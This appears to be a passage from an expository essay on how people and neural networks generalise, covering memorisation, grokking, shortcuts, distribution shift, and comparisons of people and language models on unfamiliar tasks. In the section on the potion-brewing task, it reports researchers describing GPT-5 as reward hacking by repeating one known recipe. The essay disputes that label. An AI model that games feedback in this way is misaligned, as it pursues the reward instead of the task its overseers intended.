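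The origin of people's ability to generalise matters for the argument about adding it to machines later. A machine with suitable data could learn what people learn from experience or from one another. If evolution supplied the most useful part of that ability, researchers might have to build it in or find another way for training to produce it.

### How far the premise holds

People depend heavily on familiar material. Thalmann and Schulz conclude that people have no universal ability to generalise. People do well at once when a simple rule about an obvious feature is enough, because a lifetime of experience helps them narrow the problem. Quick learning in one domain is therefore a misleading measure of how people learn in general.

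However, people can do badly in an unfamiliar domain either because they don't think of something they know that would help, or because they know nothing that would help. The tumour problem is mainly an example of the first, since a one-sentence hint from the experimenter was enough for most people to solve it. The game with hidden cues is closer to the second, although players could still use what they knew about gravity, the arrow keys and having a goal.

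The premise also doesn't establish that people do as badly as machines. Players of the smaller game made about 3,000 inputs a minute. At that rate, 20 minutes with all the visual cues hidden comes to about 60,000 inputs, while the trial-and-error program needed about 4 million to solve the smaller game. The program dates from 2018 and the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people keep some of their advantage even without much of their visual knowledge. It doesn't prove that they have a better learning method, because they still had the rest of their knowledge.

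People also fail on unfamiliar problems, so one such failure doesn't prove that a system isn't intelligent.

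## How neural networks come to generalise

Engineers choose a neural network's design, training procedure and data, and the trained network usually also handles cases it wasn't trained on. They don't build a separate part for generalisation. Anyone who hopes to extend this ability later needs to know where it comes from, which researchers still can't fully explain after a decade of work.

### Networks that can memorise anything

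Neural networks often have many more weights than training examples, yet they often do well on both those examples and new ones. Conventional wisdom held that such a model would fit its training examples perfectly but do badly on new ones. An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made the networks' success on new examples harder to explain. They gave random labels to the 50,000 small training images in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. With its design and training settings unchanged, a network with about 1.6 million weights learned all the random labels, but it did no better than guessing on new images.

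| Network and labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, real labels, with two standard aids | 100% | 89.1% |
| Convolutional network, real labels, no aids | 100% | 85.8% |
| Fully connected network, real labels, no aids | 100% | 52.4% |
| Convolutional network, random labels, no aids | 100% | 9.8% |

Two aids to generalisation are random cropping of the training images and weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, while a fully connected one treats the pixels as a plain list.

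A traditional explanation of generalisation was that a good model is too limited to fit noise. Rademacher complexity essentially measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. If the models can fit any labels, the measure reaches its maximum of 1, and the guarantee theorists derive from it becomes empty. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For 50,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, and their convolutional network had 16 times as many.

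Only the labels differ between the second and fourth rows of the table, so an explanation of generalisation that covers the network and the training procedure but leaves out the data is incomplete, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, but their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the proportion of random labels rose. So a network can learn a real pattern and memorise the exceptions at the same time.

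### Simple patterns and the path of training

One answer to the puzzle is the bias towards simple functions that Goldblum and colleagues found even in untrained language models. The order of learning seems to help too. Networks often learn simpler structure before they fit noise, according to *Memorization in image classification* (2026). If a simple pattern accounts for most of the examples, little is left to memorise. But *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), an early reply to Zhang and colleagues, points out that although the built-in preferences of networks suit real data, they aren't strict enough to rule out memorisation.

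A network can learn useful features even when it memorises its training data. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), researchers trained networks on images with completely random labels but also showed them altered copies of each image. The early layers learned features that were useful for other purposes, and only the last layers fitted the random labels.

Another answer is that the training procedure favours some solutions over others. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the error on a few examples. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, and its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and the correct output 5. The weights (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3) all fit. If training starts from (0, 0), each adjustment is proportional to the inputs, so the second weight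 is always twice the first and training ends at (1, 2). These are the smallest weights that fit, even though the training error doesn't penalise large weights. For a new input of (0, 1), the model outputs 2, while the weights (5, 0) would have given 0.

This explains only part of what happens, because smaller weights don't always generalise better. On a set of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that a standard way of preprocessing the images halved the error on new digits, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but increased the size of the smallest solution that fit the training data from about 220 to 390. The design of the network can also matter a great deal. In the table, the convolutional network is 33 percentage points more accurate on new images than the fully connected one, while the two aids add about three.

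*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) concluded that there was no satisfactory explanation yet of how neural networks generalise, and *Memorization in image classification* (2026) still treats the question as a central puzzle. The later paper also reports that networks that had memorised the same random labels gave substantially different answers on new inputs. This makes sense, because random labels contain no pattern that could determine those answers.

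### Generalisation that arrives late

In the most literal sense, an ability is "added later" when it appears late in a single training run. Power, Burda and colleagues reported an example in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, which wraps around like a clock, so that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, which gave the networks no information about the number's size or its neighbours.

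In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 and got almost all of these examples right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to become almost perfect on it. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. Their network learned addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest.

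The trained network adds by rotation. It places each number at an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. For 100 + 50, it turns 100 steps and then 50 more, passes the starting point after 113, and ends at 37, which is the right answer. It does this at five speeds at once and scores each possible answer c roughly as

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), added up over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

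If the five waves count equally, the correct answer scores 5 because every cosine equals 1, and the numbers just above and below it score about −2. With only one slow wave (k = 1), those neighbouring numbers would score 0.998 and the correct answer would score 1, so they would be hard to tell apart.

Once the researchers knew which five waves the finished network used, they could look for them earlier in training. They removed the waves from the network's output and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs, which showed how far it had come to rely on them. They also removed everything except the waves, to see how well the new mechanism worked alone. Training turned out to have three phases:

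| Passes through the training data | What happens inside the network | Answers on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | Mostly wrong |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation mechanism forms alongside the memorised answers | Still mostly wrong |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorised answers | Accuracy rises to nearly 100% |

Accuracy on unseen pairs rises suddenly, but the rotation mechanism behind it forms gradually over thousands of earlier training passes. Weight decay drives the shift from memorisation to this mechanism because the mechanism solves the task with smaller weights.

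In this experiment, the network learned a general rule after it had mastered its training examples, with no new data. Nobody gave it the rule, so this is also a created generalisation. But the researchers split a single table at random into training pairs and unseen pairs, so the network generalised only in-distribution. The experiment also shows that test scores can miss an ability that is already forming. A language model that does badly on some kind of problem might likewise have part of the mechanism it needs, but researchers would have to examine the model to find out.

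Longer training isn't always enough for a network to generalise. When Power and colleagues trained a network on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it did not generalise within their training limit, even when it saw 95% of the table. For another operation, when the network saw only 25–30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data increased training time by 40–50%. At that rate, removing 5% would make training take five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, the delay before generalisation mostly disappears, and Nanda and colleagues found that errors on training and test pairs then fell together.

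Their networks also grokked only with weight decay or something else that discourages complicated solutions, although the best-known run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) offered an explanation that doesn't depend on arithmetic. As the weights grow, training error falls and stays low, but test error falls and then rises again. A network with very large weights can therefore fit its examples quickly and generalise only after its weights have shrunk. Using this idea, they produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression. Grokking seems to be a delay that certain training conditions cause, rather than a stage that a mind or network has to go through.

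Later work has complicated the account of the mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different mechanism for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how such waves emerge from random starting weights, and compares the process to a lottery. So even for a task this simple, researchers needed years to explain how a general rule forms, and they could do it only because they already knew the rule.

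### Gwern's catapulting proposal

Gwern thinks grokking may help explain why language models need so much more data than people. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he suggests that ordinary training lets a network settle on the nearest solution that works, a mixture of memorised facts and statistical shortcuts. He guesses that the human brain, which is far bigger, keeps making large changes to itself, and that these changes prevent it from memorising much but eventually lead it to a more general solution.

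He proposes training a network in the same way. It would have more than 10 trillion weights, and perhaps over 100 trillion, compared with his estimate of about 1 trillion for models like GPT-4. The training text would be highly varied, with little repetition, and only about 100 million words long, so there would be at least 100,000 weights per word. The size of the adjustments to the weights would rise and fall in cycles. Large adjustments would "catapult" the network out of its current solution, and small ones would improve the new solution it reached.

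The network would do badly on most tests until late in training. Developers could then train it on as much ordinary text as they liked, and it would learn the facts without losing its better way of generalising. The network would therefore learn to generalise first and acquire most of its knowledge afterwards, which is the reverse of the order in the argument for adding generalisation later.

Gwern rates his own proposal "unlikely". Much of his evidence is about people. They forget most of their early childhood, and some savants (people with an extraordinary talent alongside severe disabilities) remember whole books but struggle with abstract ideas. He takes this as a sign that too much memorising gets in the way of abstraction. But he also mentions experiments in which people who memorised material better seemed to understand it better. The networks that learned from partly random labels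 also count against the idea, because they memorised and generalised at the same time.

The proposal can be tested on a small scale. Researchers could take the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems, try different training schedules, and see whether any makes errors on those problems fall faster as networks grow. They could then look inside the network for a real method of arithmetic, as Nanda and colleagues did. But Gwern knows of essentially no work on language models of the size he has in mind, and he expects early attempts to look like failures. That would make the proposal hard to refute, since a failed attempt might have been stopped too soon.

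He also describes a version for existing models, which comes closer to adding generalisation later. Developers would fine-tune a model thousands of times on one hard problem, hoping it would eventually find a new kind of solution. He knows of no earlier work on this either.

### Shortcuts

The preference for simple patterns can also limit how far a network generalises. Suppose 95% of the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A network that uses only the ground to tell them apart classifies 95% of the photographs correctly. The animal's shape is a better guide but a more complicated one, and learning it would improve accuracy by only five percentage points. A network that relied on the ground would misclassify a cow on a beach as a camel.

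Researchers call the ground in this example a shortcut feature, meaning one that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The language models that treated a negation as a sign of contradiction had learned such a shortcut. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that shortcut features tend to overshadow the more complex ones that matter. Research on category learning shows that people also prefer simple rules and make similar mistakes.

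In-distribution tests, which use new examples from the same source as the training data, can't reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works just as well on those examples. Camelyon17 is a collection of breast tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and photograph their samples differently. The task is to say whether an image contains tumour tissue. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained a range of models on images from some of the hospitals. Among models that were right 95% of the time on new images from those hospitals, accuracy at a different hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

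### Accuracy on a line

Most of the shifts that Miller and colleagues studied gave much more regular results. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, and tested each on images from its training distribution and on images from a different one. They plotted one score against the other, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For many kinds of shift, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line.

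Across 1,060 models, scores on CIFAR-10 test images accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores on a later set of images that other researchers had collected for the same ten classes. Across 162 models for satellite images, scores on images from the same years as the training data accounted for 98.4% of the variation in scores on images from later years. The models usually did worse on the later images, but the size of the drop was predictable from their scores on images like those they were trained on.

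In Zhao's equation, two models with the same error on P can have very different values of Δ, but on these shifts their values hardly differed. Longer training, more examples from the same source and different settings moved models along the line but not off it. Improving ordinary performance therefore also improved performance on the shifted images, but none of these changes gave the models any extra ability to cope with the shift. This result is more encouraging for people who expect generalisation to improve with general capability than for those who hope to add it separately.

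This linear relation doesn't always hold, as the tissue images show. Adding random noise to the pixels also weakened it, and for photographs from wildlife cameras, models first trained on other images followed a different line from models that weren't. Sanyal and colleagues showed that the relation can even reverse, so that models with better in-distribution scores do worse elsewhere. This can happen when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. A model can fit a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the right answer, and those details may change in a new setting. All these tests kept the task the same and changed only the images, so they provide little evidence about how models handle unfamiliar kinds of problem.

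### Where CLIP's robustness came from

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions from the web. It kept much more of its accuracy than earlier models did when the distribution of test images shifted. Possible reasons included the amount of data, the use of language and the training method.

Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible explanations for CLIP's robustness separately. They concluded that it came from the choice of training images, and that the size of the training set, the captions and the training method played little or no part. Robustness changed substantially when they replaced images from ImageNet, a standard collection, with images from another collection, YFCC. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still considered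 it an open question which of CLIP's distinctive features made it robust, but also stressed that comparisons must control for the training data.

CLIP's robustness may come from having seen similar images in training rather than from a better ability to generalise. If the web contains plenty of sketches, then a test made of sketches is out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet photographs but not for CLIP, which was trained on images from the web.

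In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP performs well mainly because its training images resemble the test images. They removed test-like images from the training set until it was no more similar to the tests than ImageNet was. Models trained on the remainder did worse on some tests, but their overall performance stayed high, so close resemblance between training and test images couldn't explain most of it. A later study by the same group, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), separated photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, and found that a significant part of the models' performance depended on having seen images in the same style as the test.

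The two results are compatible. A model can do well on sketches without having seen images very similar to the test ones if it has seen other sketches, but it does worse if it has never seen a sketch. Here, varied data gave the models some ability to generalise within a style, but much less to a new one.

### When varied data produce a rule

Language models are harder to test in this way, because nobody can easily remove everything of one kind from internet text. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) instead trained networks from scratch on the patterns that Marcus and colleagues had played to infants, ABA and ABB. Each problem gave one complete example and the start of another, such as "dog cat cat, sun moon", which should continue with "moon". The experiments used arbitrary symbols instead of words.

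A network could get the right answer without having anything like a rule inside it, so Li and Webb tested for a rule by changing the network's internal activity. They calculated the average difference between the activity after an ABA example and after an ABB example, then added it to the activity at the third symbol while leaving the symbols unchanged. If the network represents the rule separately from the symbols, it should now give the answer that the opposite rule requires. The flip rate is the proportion of problems on which it does.

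| What the researchers changed | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different training examples | 200 | about 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Number of symbols | 50 | 0% | 500 | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 symbols | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of symbols that only ever fill one role, A or B | 100% | about 0% | 0% | 98% |

The last row shows a controlled test of a shortcut. If every symbol appears only as an A or only as a B, the network can learn which symbols belong to which group and ignore the repetition. Li and Webb swapped the groups at test time, so the shortcut gave wrong answers. Networks trained on 100 symbols with completely fixed roles failed, but networks trained on larger vocabularies succeeded, even though the same shortcut had been available throughout their training.

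A likely reason is that the shortcut gets more complicated as the vocabulary grows, while the rule stays the same. To use the shortcut, a network has to learn which group each symbol belongs to, which means 100 facts for 100 symbols and 10,000 for 10,000. The bias towards simple solutions would then favour the shortcut when there is little variety and the rule when there is a lot. If so, the same bias can lead to good or bad generalisation depending on the data.

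The design of the network mattered surprisingly little in Li and Webb's experiments. They removed several features of the transformer that seemed relevant to handling rules, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or more. A fully connected network with no attention reached 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer. But on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a fully connected network did much worse than a convolutional one. The amount of data may explain the difference, since Li and Webb used five million training problems. Built-in assumptions may matter most when data are scarce, which is also when people do so much better than language models.

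With 50 or 100 symbols, some networks first solved the problems with a statistical method and developed the rule-like mechanism only after much more training. Ordinary test scores didn't reveal this change because they were already high. A network with about half a million weights learned the rule without first using the statistical method, while the standard one, with 86 million, reached high accuracy sooner but had a flip rate of 0% at that point. This shows that a larger network can have more room for shortcuts, but it doesn't refute Gwern's proposal, which depends on unusual training as well as size.

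### Does variety replace generalisation or produce it?

Both sides of the wider dispute can cite these results as support. Sceptics can argue that varied data are a substitute for generalisation, because developers keep adding cases until few situations are new. Optimists can reply that the variety produces generalisation, because with enough different cases, learning the rule behind them is easier for a network than fitting each one separately.

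The optimist is right about the ABA and ABB problems. With 50 symbols there are about 11 million possible problems, and the two million that Li and Webb used for training covered 18% of them. With 10,000 symbols there are about 20 million billion, and two million cover one in ten billion. The rule-like mechanism became stronger as the vocabulary grew, even though training covered a far smaller share of the problems. Similarly, the networks that inferred linear functions from examples in the prompt could succeed in directions that training had left out.

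The evidence for CLIP is more mixed, and its results on sketches support the sceptic's view that it does well where its training data covers similar cases. The evidence is probably mixed for language models too, which may have learned rules in some areas and only many examples in others. Researchers can separate the two explanations by excluding a whole kind of case from training, increasing the variety of the remaining data, and testing the model on the excluded kind. Coverage can't explain an improvement on cases that were never in the training data. Developers of large language models could run such experiments, but they would be expensive, and outsiders usually can't run them.

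If the optimist's explanation is right, generalisation would also be easier to add later, because a later training stage can supply variety that pretraining lacked. This leaves open whether RL post-training does so in practice. Li and Webb caution that their networks were small, the tasks were artificial, and the networks developed only some of the mechanisms found in large language models. The swapped test also used familiar symbols in new roles, whereas the infants recognised the pattern in entirely new syllables.

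Training on one kind of variety does not necessarily help a network handle another. Li and Webb's networks were trained on thousands of symbols and learned to ignore which symbol was which. That training would not prepare them for a completely different kind of pattern. To train a system for unforeseen situations, developers would have to work out which kinds of variety matter without knowing what those situations will be.

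## Language models and people on the same unfamiliar tasks

Researchers who compare people with large language models need tasks that pretraining probably didn't cover. The most useful studies give people and models the same new material, but newer models have usually replaced the ones tested by the time the results appear.

### A made-up ranking of chess players

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, invented rankings of Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy by how well they played chess. Both people and language models know who these five famous Americans were, but there is no accepted ranking of their chess ability, so every learner had to learn the ranking from the experiment.

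Learners saw statements only about neighbours in the ranking. If Lincoln ranked just above Einstein, they might have to judge "Lincoln is better than Einstein" and "Lincoln is worse than Einstein" as true or false. The two names in a pair always came in the same order. Four neighbouring pairs gave eight statements, and people went through these 20 times, seeing the correct answer after each response.

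The test had 40 statements and gave no feedback. Eight came from the learning stage, eight had the names the other way round ("Einstein is worse than Lincoln"), and 24 were about people who weren't neighbours. A learner who remembered the original eight and guessed the rest would get 60% right on average.

The results include only the 54 of 72 participants who got at least 80% of the statements right at the end of the learning stage. Han and McClelland also fine-tuned three models on the same statements: Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights each, and DeepSeek 67B. All three date from 2024 or earlier and are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights and train them further.

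| Average test score | Einstein above Presley | Presley above Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| People who passed the learning stage | 90% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned models | 79% | 73% |

The fine-tuned models remembered the eight original statements perfectly but did no better than guessing on the reversed ones. They did better on players further apart in the ranking, especially the top and bottom players, and Han and McClelland suspect that the two ends are easier to learn. The models were also less likely than people to accept that Presley was better than Einstein.

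The comparison favours people in one way, because it excludes the 18 who failed the learning stage, a quarter of the total, but none of the models. If those 18 had been included and had guessed throughout the test, the human averages would have been about 83% and 75%, only slightly above the models'. But the exclusion wouldn't explain the models' failure on reversed statements. People who had learned that Lincoln was better than Einstein could usually also say that Einstein was worse than Lincoln, but the models couldn't, despite perfect recall of the first statement.

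### In the weights or in the prompt

Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the "reversal curse" in 2023. A model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. One likely reason is that learning to predict B after A changes the weights that lead from A to B but doesn't require a link from B to A. People can have this kind of difficulty too. Han and McClelland mention long-running research on whether people who learn pairs of items can recall them backwards.

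The curse affects what a model learns through updates to its weights. When Han and McClelland put the statements and their answers in the prompt instead, the models passed 90% on them within two rounds, compared with an average of ten rounds for people and 35 for fine-tuning. The models also did better on the test than after fine-tuning, but worse than people, even when the prompt asked them to reason before answering.

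Much of people's advantage may come from a mental ranking that nobody had told them to make. Afterwards, 29 of the 54 reported that they had kept the full ranking in mind while learning, and 37 that they had used it during the test. Those who reported using it during the test scored about ten percentage points higher than the others and answered faster. These are self-reports, and people who found the test easy may have been readier to claim a clear method. But the pattern makes sense, because someone who has put the five in order can answer any question about them by comparing two positions.

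When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 the whole ranking as a single line, it answered almost perfectly. So it could use a ranking but didn't make one for itself. In this small case, the people who made a ranking had created a generalisation that the model needed to be given. However, the researchers asked the model to reason about the statement in front of it, and never suggested working out the whole order first. Models that have since had RL training in long written reasoning may do this without a suggestion, but the study didn't include any.

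*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares the same two ways of learning in a controlled study. Models draw conclusions more easily from a prompt than from their weights, which suggests a way to improve fine-tuning. Developers could put new facts in the prompt, have the model write down what follows from them, and add the results to the fine-tuning data.

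Spelling out every consequence of a ranking would take little extra data for five chess players, but the number of consequences grows quickly. A ranking of 100 people has 99 neighbouring pairs and 4,950 pairs in all. With four ways to phrase each comparison, there are 19,800 statements, all of which follow from one list of 100 names. A model that learned to write the list would need far less extra data than one that needed every consequence spelled out.

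Language models can struggle to reverse information even when it is in the prompt. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 54 open-weight models on text versions of standard psychological tasks. On average, the models did better than people at repeating nine digits in order (75% correct versus 33%) but worse at repeating just three digits backwards (61% versus 96%), although the digits were still in the prompt. The averages include some very small models, so the largest current ones probably do better.

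### Choosing what to practise

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let learners choose what to learn, whereas most experiments choose for them. Players brewed potions in a game by selecting two or four ingredients in the right order. On each of 144 turns, they chose one of six potions, tried a recipe, and saw whether it worked. Some recipes shared a hidden structure, so knowing one could help with another.

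Players then took a surprise test on all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others. The researchers compared the results of 175 people with 50 runs of each model.

| | Correct while learning | Correct at test, original potions | Correct at test, new potions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 4% |
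| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 6% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 4% |

Centaur is a language model that researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments so that it would behave as people do.

GPT-5 learned too few recipes to work out the new ones from them, which explains its low scores more simply than a failure to generalise does. It chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, and usually an easy one with two ingredients. Once it had found a recipe that worked, it mostly kept repeating it. Its median score at test was 17%, which is what a player who knew one recipe out of six would get.

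Molinaro and colleagues call this a sign of reward hacking, or exploiting a known way to get positive feedback. That seems a little harsh, because the instructions never told players to learn all the recipes, and brewing a potion was the only way to succeed. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort. Asking it to think step by step raised its test score on the original potions to 32%, but asking it to act like a student in the experiment made almost no difference.

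People had no more reason than GPT-5 to expect a test and were not paid for learning recipes, but they spread their attempts over the six potions and often went back through recipes they already knew. This difference is real but concerns what learners choose to learn rather than how well they generalise from it. It is relevant to the objection that a system needs to generalise well during learning, because a learner that stops exploring too early has little to generalise from.

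Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is better evidence about generalisation, because the model had learned almost every recipe and still got only 9% on the new potions. People knew fewer recipes and got 15%, but the difference in scores wasn't statistically reliable. Guessing would give about 8% for a recipe with two ingredients and 4% for one with four, so Gemini did little better than guessing and the human average wasn't far above it. At least half the people got none of the new potions right. As in the experiments with the fortress and the tumour, people may have had the knowledge they needed without noticing that it applied.

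These models all date from 2025 or earlier. The newest model Molinaro and colleagues tested was GPT-5.4, from March 2026, which played the original game on a website, as people had. It scored 27% while learning, 18% on the original potions at test and 3% on the new ones, all lower than GPT-5's scores. It often repeated choices that had failed. But it had to operate the website as well as play the game, so the lower scores don't show that newer models are worse at learning.

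### Altered alphabets

The ranking and potion tasks used new material. Another way to test generalisation is to change the surface of a familiar task. In one kind of puzzle, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and makes the same change to another. If abcd becomes abce, then ijkl should become ijkm.

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that language models could solve a wide range of analogy problems in text, including letter-string puzzles, without first being given solved examples. But the usual order of the alphabet is common in internet text, and the models may also have seen similar puzzles.

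Critics therefore changed the alphabet. Suppose e and m swap places, so m comes after d and e comes after l. The rule is still "replace the last letter with the next one", so abcd becomes abcm and ijkl becomes ijke. A solver who falls back on the usual alphabet will answer ijkm for ijkl.

*Response* (2023) used an invented alphabet and widened the step between letters from one to two. It argued that if GPT-3 could reason by analogy, it should do about equally well with any alphabet. This standard seems too strict, because people might also find an unfamiliar alphabet harder. It would be better to ask whether models' performance drops more than people's. The researchers gave the puzzles to people, but only to check that the puzzles were sound.

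Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell compared people and GPT models on analogies more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet out of their usual places, and also used an alphabet of symbols. They then asked the models which letter came next in each altered alphabet. The models were generally right, so failing to understand the new order can't be the main reason for any trouble they had with the analogies. The same check would be useful in other experiments because it separates knowing a fact from using it in longer reasoning.

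Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to earlier criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that their critics had misunderstood some of the original test materials, and presented evidence that language models can also solve the altered versions of the tasks.

The two sides may differ more in tone than in substance. A model could solve many puzzles in a scrambled alphabet and still do worse on them than on the ordinary ones. This would show that it can apply the rule beyond the familiar sequence but also depends on familiarity. Someone who treats generalisation as a matter of degree would expect both. The papers date from 2023 and 2024, so they can't show how much of this difficulty current models still have.

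### Programming in rare languages

Programming allows a more demanding version of the same test, because the language can change while the problem stays the same. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) asked models to solve 80 standard programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list, in five "esoteric" languages, which people invent as jokes or curiosities. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a strip of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Befunge-98 programs run across a two-dimensional grid. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays.

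In May 2026, the code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare. The models received full documentation for each language, so they only had to apply the rules, not discover them as in the ARC puzzles.

Sharma and Chopra tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both came out in early 2026. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving nine of the 80 problems in Befunge-98. No model solved anything in Whitespace, and none solved a problem above the easiest of the four levels in any of the rare languages. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on average.

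In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 often wrote programs that ran but gave the wrong output, while in the rarer languages most of its programs broke the rules of the language and didn't run. These failures may reflect the difficulty of the languages as well as their unfamiliarity. Their inventors made them awkward on purpose, and most human programmers would struggle to write Brainfuck from a manual without testing any code.

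A second paper, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), soon reported different results. It gave the same problems to models working as agents, which could edit files, run programs any number of times, and reuse code from earlier problems. They had three attempts at each problem to pass a set of hidden tests. The study left out the fifth language, Unlambda, because its interpreter was slow.

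GPT-5.4 solved every problem in Whitespace, Shakespeare and Befunge-98, and all but one in Brainfuck. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87% across the four languages. In an earlier result on the EsoLang-Bench website, OpenAI's Codex scored 13.8% on Brainfuck as an agent. The table shows how much GPT-5.4's Brainfuck results depended on the conditions.

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
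|---|---|
| Read the documentation and answer once | 2 |
| Revise its program up to five times after seeing the results | 5 |
| Use tools and run programs freely, but write all the Brainfuck itself | 29 |
| The same, and also write programs that produce Brainfuck | 79 |

In the last condition, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing Brainfuck directly. Python lets a programmer name each memory cell instead of keeping count of its position, as Brainfuck requires. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, and this passed.

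The models got round the unfamiliar language by going back to one they knew, which a sceptic could count against them. But a good programmer would do the same, and the instructions hadn't suggested it. To write such a Python program, the model has to understand exactly how Brainfuck behaves. When the researchers forbade this method, GPT-5.4 still solved 29 problems, nearly six times as many as with five revisions.

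The result supports the view that people can add generalisation when they use a model, by giving it tools and extra computation. The same model went from failing 94% of the Brainfuck problems to failing about 1%. The result also shows that a low score can reflect the test conditions as much as the system, since a model that can't run its code is like a programmer with a manual but no computer.

Not every model benefited. Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, solved only four Brainfuck problems with all the tools, and the larger Sonnet 4.6 solved 12. Sharma and colleagues tried to pass on the successful method, first by adding a written description of it to the instructions, and then by also supplying a small library of Python helper code that contained no solutions to the problems.

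| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | No help | Written description | Description and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |

Most students given the tumour problem needed only a hint, but the written description didn't help Sonnet 4.6. The model needed the working parts, which it could then combine on problems that the library didn't solve. So weaker models may fail on unfamiliar problems because they can't build what a good idea requires, even when somebody gives them the idea.

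Sharma and colleagues can't rule out that the models had practised these languages, and they don't claim that the tasks were strictly outside the training distribution. They also compared models only with each other and did not test human programmers learning Brainfuck under the same conditions. GPT-5.4 was the newest model in either paper.

### Invented words

Scores don't show how a learner arrives at its answers. Valentin Hofmann, Janet Pierrehumbert and colleagues studied this in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025). They used a task that English speakers do without effort, turning an adjective into a noun by adding "-ness" or "-ity", as in "happiness" and "availability".

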